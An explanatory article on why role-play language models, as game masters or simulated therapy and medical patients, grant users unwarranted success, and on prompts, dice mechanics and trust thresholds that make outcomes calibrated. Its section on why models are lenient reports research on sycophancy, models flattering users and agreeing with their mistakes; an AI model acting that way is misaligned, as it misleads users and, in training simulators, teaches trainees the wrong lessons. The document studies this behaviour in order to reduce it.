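# Prompting and fine-tuning to make role-play models impose realistic consequences

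## What does it mean for a role-play model to impose realistic consequences?

A role-play model is a language model that narrates an interactive story or plays a character in it. Players use these models as game masters in text adventures, and trainee counsellors and doctors use them as practice partners, for instance as a patient who distrusts them. A consequence is whatever happens in the fiction as a result of the user's action, including failure, injury, refusal or lost trust. Role-play models tend to be lenient, granting better outcomes than the stated rules, odds or character description warrant.

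Suppose a player's detective is running from a guard across a railway yard as a goods train passes through. The player types that the detective jumps over the train and lands on the far side. One model accepts this and describes the landing. Another asks for a dice roll to decide whether the jump succeeds. If the roll fails, the detective breaks a leg and lies beside the track as the guard approaches.

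That exchange involves three jobs. The adjudicator decides whether the jump succeeds, and it can be a rule, a program, a model or a panel of models. The narrator writes the text that the player reads. The guard is a character who should act as the game describes him, so a stubborn guard should not shrug and wander off. *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction between a language model's roles as game master, non-player character and hidden mechanic in the rules. Often one model does all three jobs in a single reply, and then its description of the landing is also the ruling that the jump succeeded.

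### Realistic means calibrated

An outcome is realistic when it is calibrated, meaning it matches the rules, odds or character description already in place. It need not be grim or follow real-world physics, so a leap that would be impossible in real life may be routine in a superhero game. Punishing a character needlessly is as much an error as being too lenient.

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives a workable version of this standard for games with dice. The models in its benchmark, which also includes a train leap, were told to call for a roll only if an action carries meaningful risk or difficulty. Otherwise, a routine action succeeds and an impossible one fails. The paper names two kinds of error. A false pass grants success without the check that the rules require, and a false check demands a roll for an action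 that should simply succeed, such as walking across an empty platform. Neither error rate is very informative alone, because a model that demands a roll for every action has no false passes but is unplayable.

If no human could clear a train, even a roll is too generous, because a lucky number would let the detective make the leap. A model may also call for the roll, get a failure, and then narrate nothing worse than a torn coat.

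When a game's rules set the odds of success, we can calculate how much skipped rolls help the player. If *p* is the chance of success on a proper roll and *f* is the share of attempts that the model lets succeed without a roll, the player's success rate is *f* + (1 − *f*)*p*. With a one-in-five chance and a model that skips the roll one time in ten, the rate is 28% instead of 20%. A single success does not show that the model is lenient, because one attempt in five should succeed anyway. Detecting leniency requires measuring the success rate over many attempts.

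Realism is harder to judge for characters, because a description like "guarded, slow to trust" gives no number to check against. The test is whether this person would have reacted this way to what the user did, so a guarded patient who softens after twenty minutes of careful listening may be realistic. *FIGS* (2026), a multi-turn evaluation of assistants, separates acknowledging what a user has shared from giving in to the user. It warns that tests confusing the two push models into paternalism. Although the evaluation concerns assistants, the distinction seems to apply to played characters too, since a patient can warm to a kind remark and still refuse the user's advice.

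A group of characters can also be miscalibrated even when each one looks plausible. *The Average Patient* (2026) compares simulated psychiatric patients with real questionnaire respondents who had the same total score. Across 17 models, the simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than the real respondents, and on most questionnaires they reported nearly every symptom at a middling level. A trainee who practises on twenty simulated patients may therefore see very little variety among them.

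### The player who cannot lose and the patient who agrees

*Skill Check* (Góngora, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the early tests of chatbots as game masters. In each test, the player attempted something the scene ruled out, and the model passed if it blocked the action and explained why. In one scene, the door of a building was on fire and the player could hardly move their arms, so they could not use anything from their backpack. When the player tried to take a bucket of water from the backpack anyway, the model allowed it and described the water opening a gap in the flames. ChatGPT, Bard and OpenAssistant together passed 4 of 30 such tests in English and Spanish.

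Some of those failures occurred because the models were weak. OpenAssistant often produced nonsense, and all three systems are long out of date. But Góngora and colleagues also noticed that the models kept changing the story to fit whatever the player said or tried, a problem that better writing does not fix. Chen and colleagues found that models from 2025 and 2026 still erred almost entirely on the side of leniency.

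Strict enforcement can annoy fair players as well as stop unfair ones. In *CriticaLLM* (Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues, 2026), nine experienced players tried an automated game master in which a separate judge model screens every action. All nine had an action rejected. Six leaned towards calling the rejections legitimate and three did not, though the sample is small.

When role-play is used for professional training, the user is a trainee, and winning means getting the patient to open up, calm down or accept advice. *PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) describes a persistent finding that simulated therapy clients disclose too readily, accept the therapist's reinterpretations without resistance and resolve their core problem within one session. In *Is This Really a Human Peer Supporter?* (2025), experts who reviewed practice sessions made similar complaints. One called the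 simulated client "too perfect", and another thought it implausible that a distressed person would be "positive and happy" within 11 minutes. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (Mohta, Sethi and colleagues, 2026) identifies oversharing as one of the two most common problems in the field, along with too little variety in patients' behavior.

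Leniency makes a game dull, and in a simulated patient it may teach trainees the wrong thing. The best evidence that trainees learn from consequences comes from *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (Louie, Shah and colleagues, 2025). The study randomly assigned 94 novice counsellors to practise with simulated patients, either with or without written feedback. The patients were instructed to resist suggestions, and both groups came to make fewer of them. But the patients did not respond any differently to empathy, and empathy got worse among the novices who practised without feedback, with an effect size of 0.52, conventionally medium. Louie and colleagues think the missing reaction is a likely cause, along with a final patient who was less forthcoming than the earlier ones. If they are right, a simulator has to reward good conduct realistically as well as penalise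 bad conduct.

One participant in the same study found the patient's resistance unconvincing. The patient seemed stuck in a loop of polite refusal, whereas most real people would say "good idea" by the third or fourth suggestion just to end the conversation. On this view, a realistic patient would sometimes agree without meaning it.

### Why models are lenient

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually train a model in stages, starting with pre-training, which teaches it to predict the next word or word fragment across a huge body of text. Supervised fine-tuning continues the training on chosen examples of prompts and good replies. Preference optimization then shifts the model towards the kinds of reply that people preferred in comparisons. Broadly, fine-tuning means any further training of an existing model on chosen examples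 or rewards.

The usual explanation of leniency is that this training rewards pleasing the user. Researchers call the result sycophancy, and they have mostly studied it in assistants that endorse a user's mistaken belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how preference optimization can make it worse. A reward model learns from human comparisons to give each reply a score *r*. In the idealised case, training multiplies the old probability of each reply by e^(β*r*), where β is the strength of the optimization, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. If a model agrees with a user's mistake 30% of the time, and every agreeing reply scores one point more than every correcting one, then at β = 1 the odds of agreement grow by a factor of about 2.7 and the rate rises to 54%. If raters prefer to read that the detective landed safely, training should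 make safe landings more likely in the same way, though this is an inference from research on beliefs, not stories.

Preference optimization may not be the main cause of sycophancy, however. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after every training stage, using three benchmarks. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, each model already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference optimization, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that agreement grows if the reward favours it. But it suggests that models learn much of their sycophancy earlier, from text and example conversations, so changing only the preference stage might not remove it.

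An assistant's sycophancy doesn't carry over directly to the characters it plays. In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) gave 13 small models 275 personas and asked for their views on users' opinions. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas agreed more. But taking on a persona usually lowered agreement, in one model from 36% to an average of 5%. This is mildly good news for anyone writing a difficult character, although agreeing with an opinion differs from giving in during a scene.

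The other explanation is safety training, which discourages the harm, deceit and hostility that a convincing villain needs. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and used a language model to score how faithfully they played them. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains. Most of the fall came between flawed but decent characters (3.14) and egoists (2.71), and models lost the most points on traits such as manipulation and deceit. These results fit the safety explanation, but the study compared finished models, so it can't isolate safety training as the cause.

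The two pressures can act separately. The detective's leap involves no villain and needs no cruelty, so a model that lets it succeed is more plausibly accommodating the player. If a player asks for a merciless game, pleasing them means letting the detective die, so a model that still softens the outcome is held back by something else. There is experimental support from outside role-play. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) altered fine-tuning so that their largest model learned 62% less sycophancy than it otherwise would have, and its refusal of directly harmful requests rose by only 2.1%. The separation is incomplete, because when the harmful request came with pressure to comply, the same kind of intervention recovered refusals that sycophantic training had weakened.

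Models may also have a general positive bias that neither account fully covers. *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) reports that relationships between characters are markedly more positive in model-written stories than in human ones, even though those stories have no player whose success the model could be protecting.

### Where a remedy can act

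Developers can intervene at four points, and the leap shows the difference between them.

They can change the instructions in the system prompt, the operator's standing text placed before the conversation. It might state that characters can be injured and that the player's account of an outcome does not make it so. The system prompt and the conversation must both fit in the context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. A long adventure can exceed that limit, so Berlaimont and colleagues give the model a plot summary, only the last three phases of play, and notes attached to places on the map. If this record omits the detective's broken leg, the model could have the detective run again.

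They can add a setting, an explicit value for how hard it is to succeed or how strongly a character resists. This could be a target number on the dice for the leap, or a label such as "Resistance: High" for a simulated client. Sabour and colleagues criticise the use of such labels in earlier simulators because the same level of resistance applies to every topic. *ResidencyRL* (2026) uses more detailed instructions to produce patients who range from cooperative and articulate to evasive and poorly informed about health.

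Developers can have a program decide whether an action succeeds, instead of leaving that to the narrator. The program rolls dice for a jump, for example, and the narrator has to describe the result. The same method works for characters. In the system of Mohta and colleagues, a learning algorithm picks a simulated patient's feeling, stance, kind of reply and intensity from 672 possible combinations, and a language model then puts the reply into words.

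Another option is to change the model's weights by fine-tuning it on stories where people who jump at trains get hurt, or on dialogues where patients push back. In *Beyond Compliance*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned on 1,849 counselling sessions, 1,761 of which contain resistance. They did this instead of just adjusting the prompt, which is easier, because they argue that prompting an already compliant model makes it only superficially difficult.

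## How much do system-prompt instructions change?

Rewriting the system prompt is the easiest of the four remedies, because the operator only has to edit text. Instructions can make a simulated patient resist advice, and trainees notice when they do. Liu and colleagues therefore seem too pessimistic in expecting little from this remedy because they think a compliant model playing a difficult part stays compliant underneath. But the patient tends to resist in the same way whatever the trainee does, and nobody seems to have measured how much a stricter prompt helps a game master.

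### What each kind of instruction leaves open

The simplest instruction is a request about tone, such as "be harsh", which doesn't specify which actions should fail. A model could follow it by describing sleet, a snarling guard and a bruising landing, but still let the detective clear the train. It could also be too harsh and have him break an ankle on an empty platform.

Given a role such as "you are an impartial game master", the model draws on what it learned about game masters from its training text, including that they ask for dice rolls. But human game masters differ a lot, and many bend the rules to keep a story moving, so the role alone doesn't specify how strict the model should be.

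A conditional rule ties a trigger to a response, as in "call for a roll only if failure matters". Such a rule is useful because someone can check afterwards whether the model obeyed it. But the model still has to judge whether the trigger applies, and a model biased towards helping the player can classify a jump as easy for an athletic detective and skip the roll. The rule also doesn't specify what happens after a failed roll.

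A character description has a similar gap. If it calls a guard "stubborn and suspicious of strangers", the model must infer whether he would take a bribe.

Worked examples, which are sample situations paired with the right outcome, can show where a limit lies when a rule would be hard to phrase, but they can also undercut the rule. Louie and colleagues told one of their simulated patients, a student called Jane, to be reluctant to open up and to show little insight. In the sample line that follows, Jane confides that "this voice in my head keeps saying I'm not good enough". That is very open for a guarded patient, so a model that imitates it will break the rule it was meant to illustrate.

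Suppose an operator starts with this prompt:

> You are the game master of a gritty detective story. Be harsh and realistic.

A more specific version might be:

> You are an impartial game master. The player decides what the detective attempts, and you decide what happens. Routine actions succeed and impossible ones fail. If an action could go either way and failure would matter, ask for a roll and stop there until you have the result. A failed roll has a consequence, such as an injury, a lost item or an alerted guard, that lasts until something in the story resolves it.
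>
> For example, walking along an empty platform succeeds, grabbing the ladder of a moving wagon needs a roll, and trying to jump clean over the train fails and injures the detective.

The model can let the detective land safely under the first prompt, but doing so breaks a rule in the second, as does calling for a roll to cross the platform. The model still has to judge every action that falls between the ladder and the jump. It also decides how severe the consequences of a failed roll are, and could arguably count a torn coat as a lost item. The second prompt is only an illustration, and nobody has measured how well it works.

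### Villains from a character description

The largest test of what a character description can do by itself is Moral RolePlay, the benchmark in which Yi and colleagues had models play 800 characters from literary scenes. It has four moral levels:

- Paragons are virtuous and selfless, like Jean Valjean.
- Flawed-but-good characters mean well but have faults or use questionable methods.
- Egoists put themselves first and manipulate people, without necessarily wishing them harm.
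- Villains, such as the cruel young king Joffrey Baratheon, set out to hurt others or cause chaos.

The short prompt told the model that it was an expert actor, named the character, and asked it to keep everything in that character's persona and tone. A profile of the character and a description of the scene followed. Yi and colleagues chose the acting frame to distinguish poor acting from a refusal to play the part. Where a model accepted a separate system message, they kept it neutral. The template had no rules about what the character must do in a given situation.

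A language model then read each portrayal, listed the places where the character acted against the given traits, and rated each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the sum of the ratings, *D*ₘ is the rating of the worst lapse, and *T* is the number of times the character speaks. The last term makes up for the fact that a longer part offers more chances to slip.

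In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 played Maeve, an ancient queen who gets her way through charm and deceit. The judge deducted 5 points because she gave away the location of a key for little in return, and 3 because she snarled and raged. If she spoke six times, her score would be 5 − 4 − 0.5 + 0.9, or 1.4.

The table gives average scores. The first row covers all 18 models, and the other rows cover the smaller sets Yi and colleagues used to test two changes to the setup.

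| Setup | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| "You are playing the role of…" | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| "You are the character of…" | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Without reasoning first | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| With reasoning first | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

For parts of equal length, the gap of 0.59 between paragons and villains is roughly how much a character's score drops when its worst lapse is one point more severe. So the models played villains noticeably, but not drastically, worse.

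Reasoning before answering did not improve how models played villains. Seven of the models can answer either directly or after writing out their reasoning, and their villains were slightly worse, by 0.02, with reasoning. Yi and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes models more cautious, but the difference is too small to show that. Telling the model that it *is* the character, instead of that it is playing one, also made almost no difference to villains.

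The choice of model mattered far more than either change. With the same kind of prompt, GLM-4.6 scored 2.96 on villains and Qwen3-Max scored 2.33. GLM-4.6 played villains best even though it ranked only tenth on Arena, a leaderboard of general chat quality.

These results are evidence against relying on a bare description, but they don't show that prompts in general fail. Yi and colleagues did not try conditional rules such as "lie whenever the truth would cost you something", and they say that the problem requires searching a wider range of prompts. Switching on a model's reasoning is also different from instructing it to work out what the character wants before it replies. The models all date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

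The benchmark also has no player who is trying to win, so any link to consequences is inferred. Maeve's scene does suggest one, because a schemer who gives away the key makes the game easier for the person talking to her. Models also often replaced manipulation with open aggression, so an instruction to "be harsh" might produce a guard who shouts at the detective but poses little threat because he lets slip where the exit is.

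### Patients with and without instructions to resist

Simulated patients come closer to the question because a real user is trying to achieve something with them. In *Scaffolding Empathy*, Steenstra, Nouraei and Bickmore (2025) built SimPatient to let counsellors practise motivational interviewing, which means drawing out a patient's own reasons for changing. The simulated patients had an alcohol problem. GPT-4o wrote their lines from a persona profile and the conversation so far. After every message, a second copy of the model updated scores from 1 to 10 for the patient's control over drinking, confidence, awareness of the problem, and attraction to alcohol.

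Ten professional counsellors and eight students each had three ten-minute sessions with one patient. On average, they rated the realism of the patient's changes 7.9 out of 10, but several wanted more resistance and more ambivalence about change. One professional asked for "really hardcore resistance". Another pointed out that counsellors use many motivational interviewing skills when a patient resists. Steenstra and colleagues concluded that their patients mostly came across as motivated and ready to change.

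A sample session in the paper shows what the participants meant. The patient's attraction to alcohol is at the maximum of 10, yet it opens by thanking the counsellor for the space to talk, and by its third reply it volunteers that drinking isn't helping. Some insight was to be expected because its awareness score is high, but it doesn't resist the counsellor at any point.

The participants also had to guess which persona they had met. They identified gender 94% of the time and occupation 72% of the time, but there was no significant agreement on personality type. Gender was easy to guess because the patient appeared as an animated figure, and a patient can mention their job. Personality has to show in the patient's behavior, which a description leaves to the model.

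The study did not test a prompt that demanded resistance, so it can't show what such an instruction would have added. Its results are consistent with the oversharing that Sabour and colleagues describe in simulators that put a client's full profile in the prompt. They attribute this to profiles that don't distinguish what the client would share from what the client would keep private.

Louie and colleagues did write resistance into the prompt in their study of 94 novice counsellors. During a 75-minute video call, each novice chatted by text with three simulated patients in the same order: a lonely man estranged from his parents for ten minutes, a veteran in court-ordered therapy for twenty, and Jane for ten. The second chat was for practice, and one group could read feedback during it.

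Each patient's prompt combined a scenario with eight to ten rules, which Louie and colleagues based largely on advice from experienced counsellors. The first and last patients shared a rule that whenever the counsellor made a suggestion, the patient should show some scepticism or reluctance to accept it immediately, for instance by questioning whether it was feasible.

The instruction had a visible effect, as participants consistently noticed that the patients resisted advice. The evidence is mostly their remarks, not a count of refusals. One participant welcomed the "stubbornness" as preparation for real clients, while another found a patient "very cold" and felt discouraged. For each patient, at least 88 of the 94 participants rated authenticity 5 or higher out of 7. Novices may not be the best judges of authenticity, but experienced counsellors had also rated these patients highly in earlier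 work.

Louie and colleagues then used trained classifiers to compare the novices' messages in the first and last chats. The changes are in percentage points of all messages:

| Kind of message | Practice only | Practice with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate suggestions | −5.9 | −5.5 |
| Strong empathy | −9.6 | +5.4 |
| Strong questions | +2.4 | +6.6 |
| Strong reflections | +1.4 | +3.7 |

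Among those who only practised, the two falls were statistically significant. Among those who also received feedback, the gains in questions and reflections were significant, while the fall in suggestions narrowly missed significance. The groups differed clearly on empathy, by 15 points.

Since inappropriate suggestions fell almost equally with and without feedback, Louie and colleagues attribute the drop to the patients' scepticism. That is plausible, but the study randomized only the feedback. Nobody practised with a compliant patient, so there is no way to tell how much the scepticism contributed.

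It is also unclear how well participants learned the lesson. After the final chat, 48% of the practice-only group still said they had done well at making suggestions, compared with 14% of the group with feedback. Some in the practice-only group reported repeatedly rephrasing the same solution to win the patient over.

*Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (Louie, Converse and colleagues, 2026), a later classroom trial, followed 25 graduate students for five weeks. It doesn't fill the gap because it randomized only the review exercise after each session. When asked about improvements, 17 of the students wanted feedback from the patient's point of view.

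### Why the refusals sound alike

The prompt may explain why the trainee thought a patient was stuck in a loop of polite refusal. Its rule applies to every suggestion, good or bad. The word "immediately" implies that the patient could eventually agree, but the prompt doesn't specify what would persuade them. It also has no rule about empathy, so a model could follow every instruction and still treat a perceptive remark exactly like a clumsy one. Similarly, Sabour and colleagues criticise simulators that add a "resistant" style to the prompt, because the client then resists whether the therapist is empathic or dismissive.

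The patient did not refuse every suggestion. When one trainee suggested speaking to a religious leader, the patient responded openly, so the trainee stayed with the idea. But a trainee who meets the same doubt after every suggestion mostly learns to stop making suggestions, which is close to what the practice-only group did.

Adding rules might help, but rules can conflict. The veteran's scenario makes him hostile, sure that his problems are other people's fault, and quick to shut down any talk of his own failings. Yet one of his rules requires him to express uncertainty and seek the helper's guidance in difficult situations. These instructions are almost incompatible, so the model has to choose between them in each reply.

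So prompts can work. With a few sentences of instruction, GPT-4o, by now an old model, played patients that novices found both believable and hard to help. But these prompts were carefully made. Louie and colleagues picked the best-rated patients from a project in which counsellors had tested the simulations and supplied the rules, so an operator who just types "be difficult" should expect less. The chats also lasted only ten to twenty minutes, so we can learn little from them about whether instructions lose their effect over a long session.

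The prompts did not make resistance depend on the user. In SimPatient, the patient's inner state shifted in response to the counsellor, but the patient hardly resisted. Some newer simulators try to combine resistance with responsiveness by tracking the patient's trust during the conversation.

### Lenient and strict game masters

None of this shows how much a strict prompt would help in the railway yard. No published study appears to give the same model a lenient and a strict game-master prompt and compare how often players avoid the consequences of their actions.

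The benchmark by Chen and colleagues comes closest to answering this question. Its models had an explicit rule about when to call for a roll and still erred towards leniency, which shows that a strict prompt is not enough to remove the problem. But the benchmark has no results from a lenient prompt for comparison, so we can't tell whether the rule prevented most of the false passes or hardly any. Comparing separate studies wouldn't help, because they use different models, scenes and scoring.

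The missing experiment would not be hard to run. People would first sort a list of actions into routine, risky and impossible, and one model would then rule on every action under both prompts. Researchers should count false checks as well as false passes.

Suppose the strict prompt cut false passes on risky actions from 30% to 20%. A player with a 20% chance on a proper roll would then succeed 36% of the time instead of 44%, which is still far too often. Testing about 290 risky actions under each prompt would give an 80% chance of detecting the drop in false passes from 30% to 20% at the 5% significance level. Someone would also have to read what the model narrates after each failed roll to see whether the failure has consequences for the player.

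## How does a difficulty setting work?

A difficulty setting replaces part of the model's judgement with an explicit value, but the value only helps if the outcome depends on it. A program can guarantee this for a dice roll. For a simulated patient, developers often write the level into the prompt and rely on the model to act on it, although some newer systems handle part of this in code.

### The odds on a 20-sided die

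Many tabletop games settle risky actions with a 20-sided die. The player rolls, adds a modifier *m* for the character's skill or circumstances, and succeeds if the total is at least the difficulty *D*. The roll therefore has to be *D* − *m* or higher, which leaves 21 − *D* + *m* winning faces. The chance of success is

*P* = (21 − *D* + *m*) / 20

If the formula gives less than 0, the action always fails, and if it gives more than 1, the action always succeeds.

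Suppose grabbing the ladder of a moving wagon has a difficulty of 9. With no modifier, the detective succeeds on any roll from 9 to 20, which is 12 of the 20 faces, or 60%. If he gets +2 for being athletic, a 7 or an 8 is also enough, and his chance rises to 70%.

Only the difference between *D* and *m* matters, so a generous modifier can undo a strict difficulty:

| Difficulty | No modifier | +2 | +5 |
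|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 60% | 70% | 85% |
| 14 | 35% | 45% | 60% |
| 18 | 15% | 25% | 40% |

An operator who wants a harsher game might raise the difficulty from 9 to 14, which cuts the detective's chance of success to 35%. If the narrator then awards +5 for a clever plan, the chance returns to 60%. Each bonus point adds five percentage points, which matters most when the odds are poor. At a difficulty of 18, a +2 bonus makes success two-thirds more likely, raising the chance from 15% to 25%. Allowing retries has a similar effect, since a player with a 15% chance per attempt succeeds 39% of the time when given three attempts.

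A lenient model could therefore apply the difficulty exactly and still let the player win too often. Whoever sets the difficulty, the operator also needs to limit the modifiers and decide whether players may try again. A program could limit the modifiers by looking them up on a character sheet, for instance.

The operator can write "difficulty 14" in the prompt and leave the model to work out what should follow, or have a program roll the die, do the sum and pass the model only the result. A model that reads the number from the prompt may misapply or ignore it. When code enforces the number, the model can't determine whether the detective succeeds, though it can still describe a failure too gently.

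### Levels that the model reads

The patients in *ResidencyRL* have a difficulty setting of the first kind. In this simulator, the clinical AI being trained plays the doctor and Gemini 3.5 Flash plays the patient. Only the adversarial safety scenarios, 2,583 of roughly 57,000 training scenarios, have difficulty levels. In one type of safety scenario, the patient has a medical emergency but plays down the symptoms, blames them on something harmless and resists going to hospital.

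A level 1 patient gives in after a single direct question. A level 3 patient keeps up the deception over several turns, deflects even direct questions, and reveals the critical details only after persistent, empathetic probing. These descriptions are much better than a label such as "Resistance: High", because a reader of the transcript can count the direct questions and check whether the patient held out. They also specify what should eventually win the patient over, which the prompts of Louie and colleagues did not. The level stays fixed for the whole conversation.

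The patient model also checks its own work. Before each reply, it identifies the doctor's questions, consults the patient's record, drafts an answer and compares the draft with a list of eleven failure modes, which include cooperating too much and knowing more than the patient plausibly would. But all of this happens in a single call to the model, so no separate component can reject a bad draft. A model that tends to help the doctor may well approve a draft that is too helpful.

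Keeping a secret requires the same kind of restraint from the model. One example patient has swollen lips because of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug that she started two weeks ago. Her prompt includes the drug's name and an instruction to withhold it unless the doctor asks for the exact name or class. In the sample conversation, she mentions only "a blood pressure pill" when the doctor asks about blood pressure medication, and she names the drug when the doctor asks what it is called. Because the name is in the prompt throughout, only the instruction keeps the model from revealing it sooner.

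*VeriSim* (Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues, 2026) tested checks on a different patient simulator by measuring how often simulated patients invented symptoms or other medical facts. The rate was 24.2% without a check and 17.8% with a check that relied on prompting alone. A stricter check reduced it to 6.7% by extracting each medical claim from the draft, comparing it with the patient's record and a medical database, and sending false claims back for rewriting. The stricter check still used a language model to judge the claims, but that model had specific evidence to judge against. These figures are for invented facts, and it is an inference that checks would reduce excessive cooperation in the same way.

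### How closely models follow a number

The best measurements of how models respond to a number in the prompt concern writing style. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a model instructions such as "formality: 2/7" and varied the number from 1 to 7. A second model then rated the intensity of each style on the same scale. Each one-point increase in the requested number raised the rating by only 0.32 points on average, compared with one point if the model had followed the number perfectly. Going from the lowest setting to the highest would therefore raise the rating by about two points instead of six.

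Zhang and colleagues also tried a method that acts on the model's word choices directly. For each possible next word or word fragment, a program compares its probability with and without the style phrase in the prompt, then scales the difference by a factor λ:

log *p*(λ) = log *p*(without) + λ [log *p*(with) − log *p*(without)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and λ = 1 matches ordinary prompting. If the phrase makes a word twice as likely, λ = 3 makes it eight times as likely, before the program rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This nearly doubled the effect of each step, to 0.61. The method is a compromise between reading and enforcing, since code controls the strength of the instruction but the model still determines what it means.

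These results come from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the rating model's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. A larger model may follow numbers more closely. Formality is also much simpler than resistance, which should depend on what the user has just done. Still, a patient set to 6 out of 7 may not be twice as difficult as one set to 3.

Replacing numbers with words doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating the Smooth Control of Attribute Intensity in Text Generation with LLMs* (2024) found that one fixed set of intensity words could not reliably produce the requested strengths across different attributes. The models it tested are old now, but if the finding carries over to characters, "slightly" and "extremely" may need separate tuning for hostility and for distrust.

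### Secrets that the writing model never sees

If the model that writes the patient's lines doesn't know a secret, it can't give the secret away. Mohta and colleagues build their simulated psychiatric patient around this idea. When the clinician says something, the system works through these steps:

1. A language model called the state manager updates the patient's feelings and stance towards the clinician, using the clinician's words, the patient's profile and the conversation so far.
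2. The patient's trust rises if the clinician was considerate, falls if the clinician was dismissive, and otherwise stays the same.
3. A learning algorithm chooses how the patient will behave. It picks one of 7 feelings, 4 stances, 8 kinds of reply and 3 strengths, which gives 7 × 4 × 8 × 3 = 672 combinations.
4. A disclosure control decides which hidden facts are available. Each fact has a trust threshold and an opening condition, and the control releases the fact only when the conversation satisfies both.
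5. A second language model writes the reply. It receives the chosen behaviour, any released facts, the last 12 exchanges and a short memory of what the patient has already revealed.

Suppose a patient has secretly stopped taking his medication, and this fact becomes available only if trust is high enough and the clinician asks about tablets. If the clinician asks too early, the patient won't reveal it, because the model writing his replies hasn't been given the fact. Mohta and colleagues also remove unrevealed facts from the profile before another model updates the memory, since a summary could otherwise leak them.

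Withholding facts from the model may create a different problem. If the model doesn't know whether the patient takes his tablets, it might answer a question about them with invented details that clash with the real answer later. A simple "yes, every day" would be fine, since patients do lie, but an invented story about last week's visit to the pharmacy could be harder to reconcile.

The learning algorithm in step 3 is a contextual bandit, a method that tries options, receives a reward for each attempt and learns which options suit which situations. It predicts a reward for each of the 672 behaviours and adds a bonus if it has little data on that behaviour. It then chooses each behaviour with a probability proportional to e^(*S*/*T*), where *S* is the predicted reward plus any bonus, and a smaller *T* makes the highest-scoring behaviours more likely. It also shares what it learns between similar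 behaviours, so it doesn't need to try all 672 in every situation. In an earlier design, the state manager chose the behaviour, but this added cost and could slow the patient's replies.

The reward comes from fixed checks and a language model that evaluates the reply, including how well it suits the patient and whether it sounds natural. This evaluator could reintroduce leniency. If it rates pleasant, forthcoming patients more highly, training will produce more of them.

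The three strengths also work differently from the levels in *ResidencyRL*. The algorithm picks a strength for each reply, so the patient can be mild about one question and fierce about the next. This means an instructor can't just ask for a level 3 patient. Raising the trust thresholds would be a more direct way to make the case harder.

There is no evidence yet that this design works. Mohta and colleagues describe the work as in progress. They plan to compare the learning algorithm with a language model that chooses behaviours, including on how often hidden information leaks, but their first posted version gives no results from that comparison.

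### Trust thresholds for each topic

PatientAct, the therapy-client simulator by Sabour and colleagues, uses a similar gate and does have results. They argue against a single resistance level because real clients guard some subjects much more than others. A client may talk freely about poor sleep but avoid any mention of childhood, and the subjects they avoid change as trust develops. A single level would make the client too guarded about sleep or too open about childhood.

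PatientAct therefore breaks most of the client's profile into separate items and gives each one a trust threshold between 1.0 and 4.0. At a trust level of 1.0 the client refuses to engage, and at 4.0 they are fully open. Everyday symptoms have low thresholds and painful memories have high ones. Trust starts at 2.5. After each exchange, a language model judges whether trust has changed, and any change is 0.25 or 0.5 in either direction. Reaching a memory with a threshold of 4.0 therefore takes at least three gains of 0.5 or six of 0.25.

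The therapist raises trust by respecting a refusal, accurately naming something the client hasn't said, or tolerating a silence. An ordinary empathic remark isn't enough. Pushing for disclosure or missing signs of resistance lowers trust. Trust also depends on how the client relates to people, so avoidant clients build it slowly and anxious ones lose it easily when they sense rejection.

One example profile describes a student who sleeps badly. When she was 13, she told a caregiver that she felt overwhelmed, and the caregiver said she was being dramatic. The system can give the writing model the sleep problem as soon as the therapist asks about sleep. If the therapist asks about her childhood too soon, the system withholds the memory and signals only that the topic is sensitive.

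Further calls to the language model then determine the client's emotional reaction, her behaviour and, if she resists, which of seven forms her resistance takes. These include very short answers, changing the subject, hostility, and agreeing with everything without engaging. One of Louie and colleagues' trainees expected the last of these from a real person who wanted to end the conversation.

The gate enforces its thresholds more firmly than an instruction would, but it relies on numbers from language models. One model sets the thresholds in advance, and another rates how much trust the therapist has gained. If the second model rates this trust too highly, the client will open up too early even though the gate works correctly. A dice roll has the same weakness when its modifier is too generous.

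Sabour and colleagues compared PatientAct with three earlier simulators on 40 clinical situations. GPT-4o played every client, and the same automated therapist talked to each one for 15 turns. Annotators with a background in psychology rated a sample of the conversations from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced them. The annotators also rated versions of PatientAct with one part removed:

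| System | Pacing of disclosure | Quality of resistance | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PatientAct | 4.15 | 3.82 | 4.15 |
| All items available at any trust level | 3.22 | 2.88 | 3.32 |
| Whole profile in the prompt | 3.40 | 2.78 | 3.27 |
| No separate choice of reaction and behaviour | 3.75 | 2.98 | 3.55 |
| Best earlier simulator on each measure | 3.65 | 3.15 | 3.52 |

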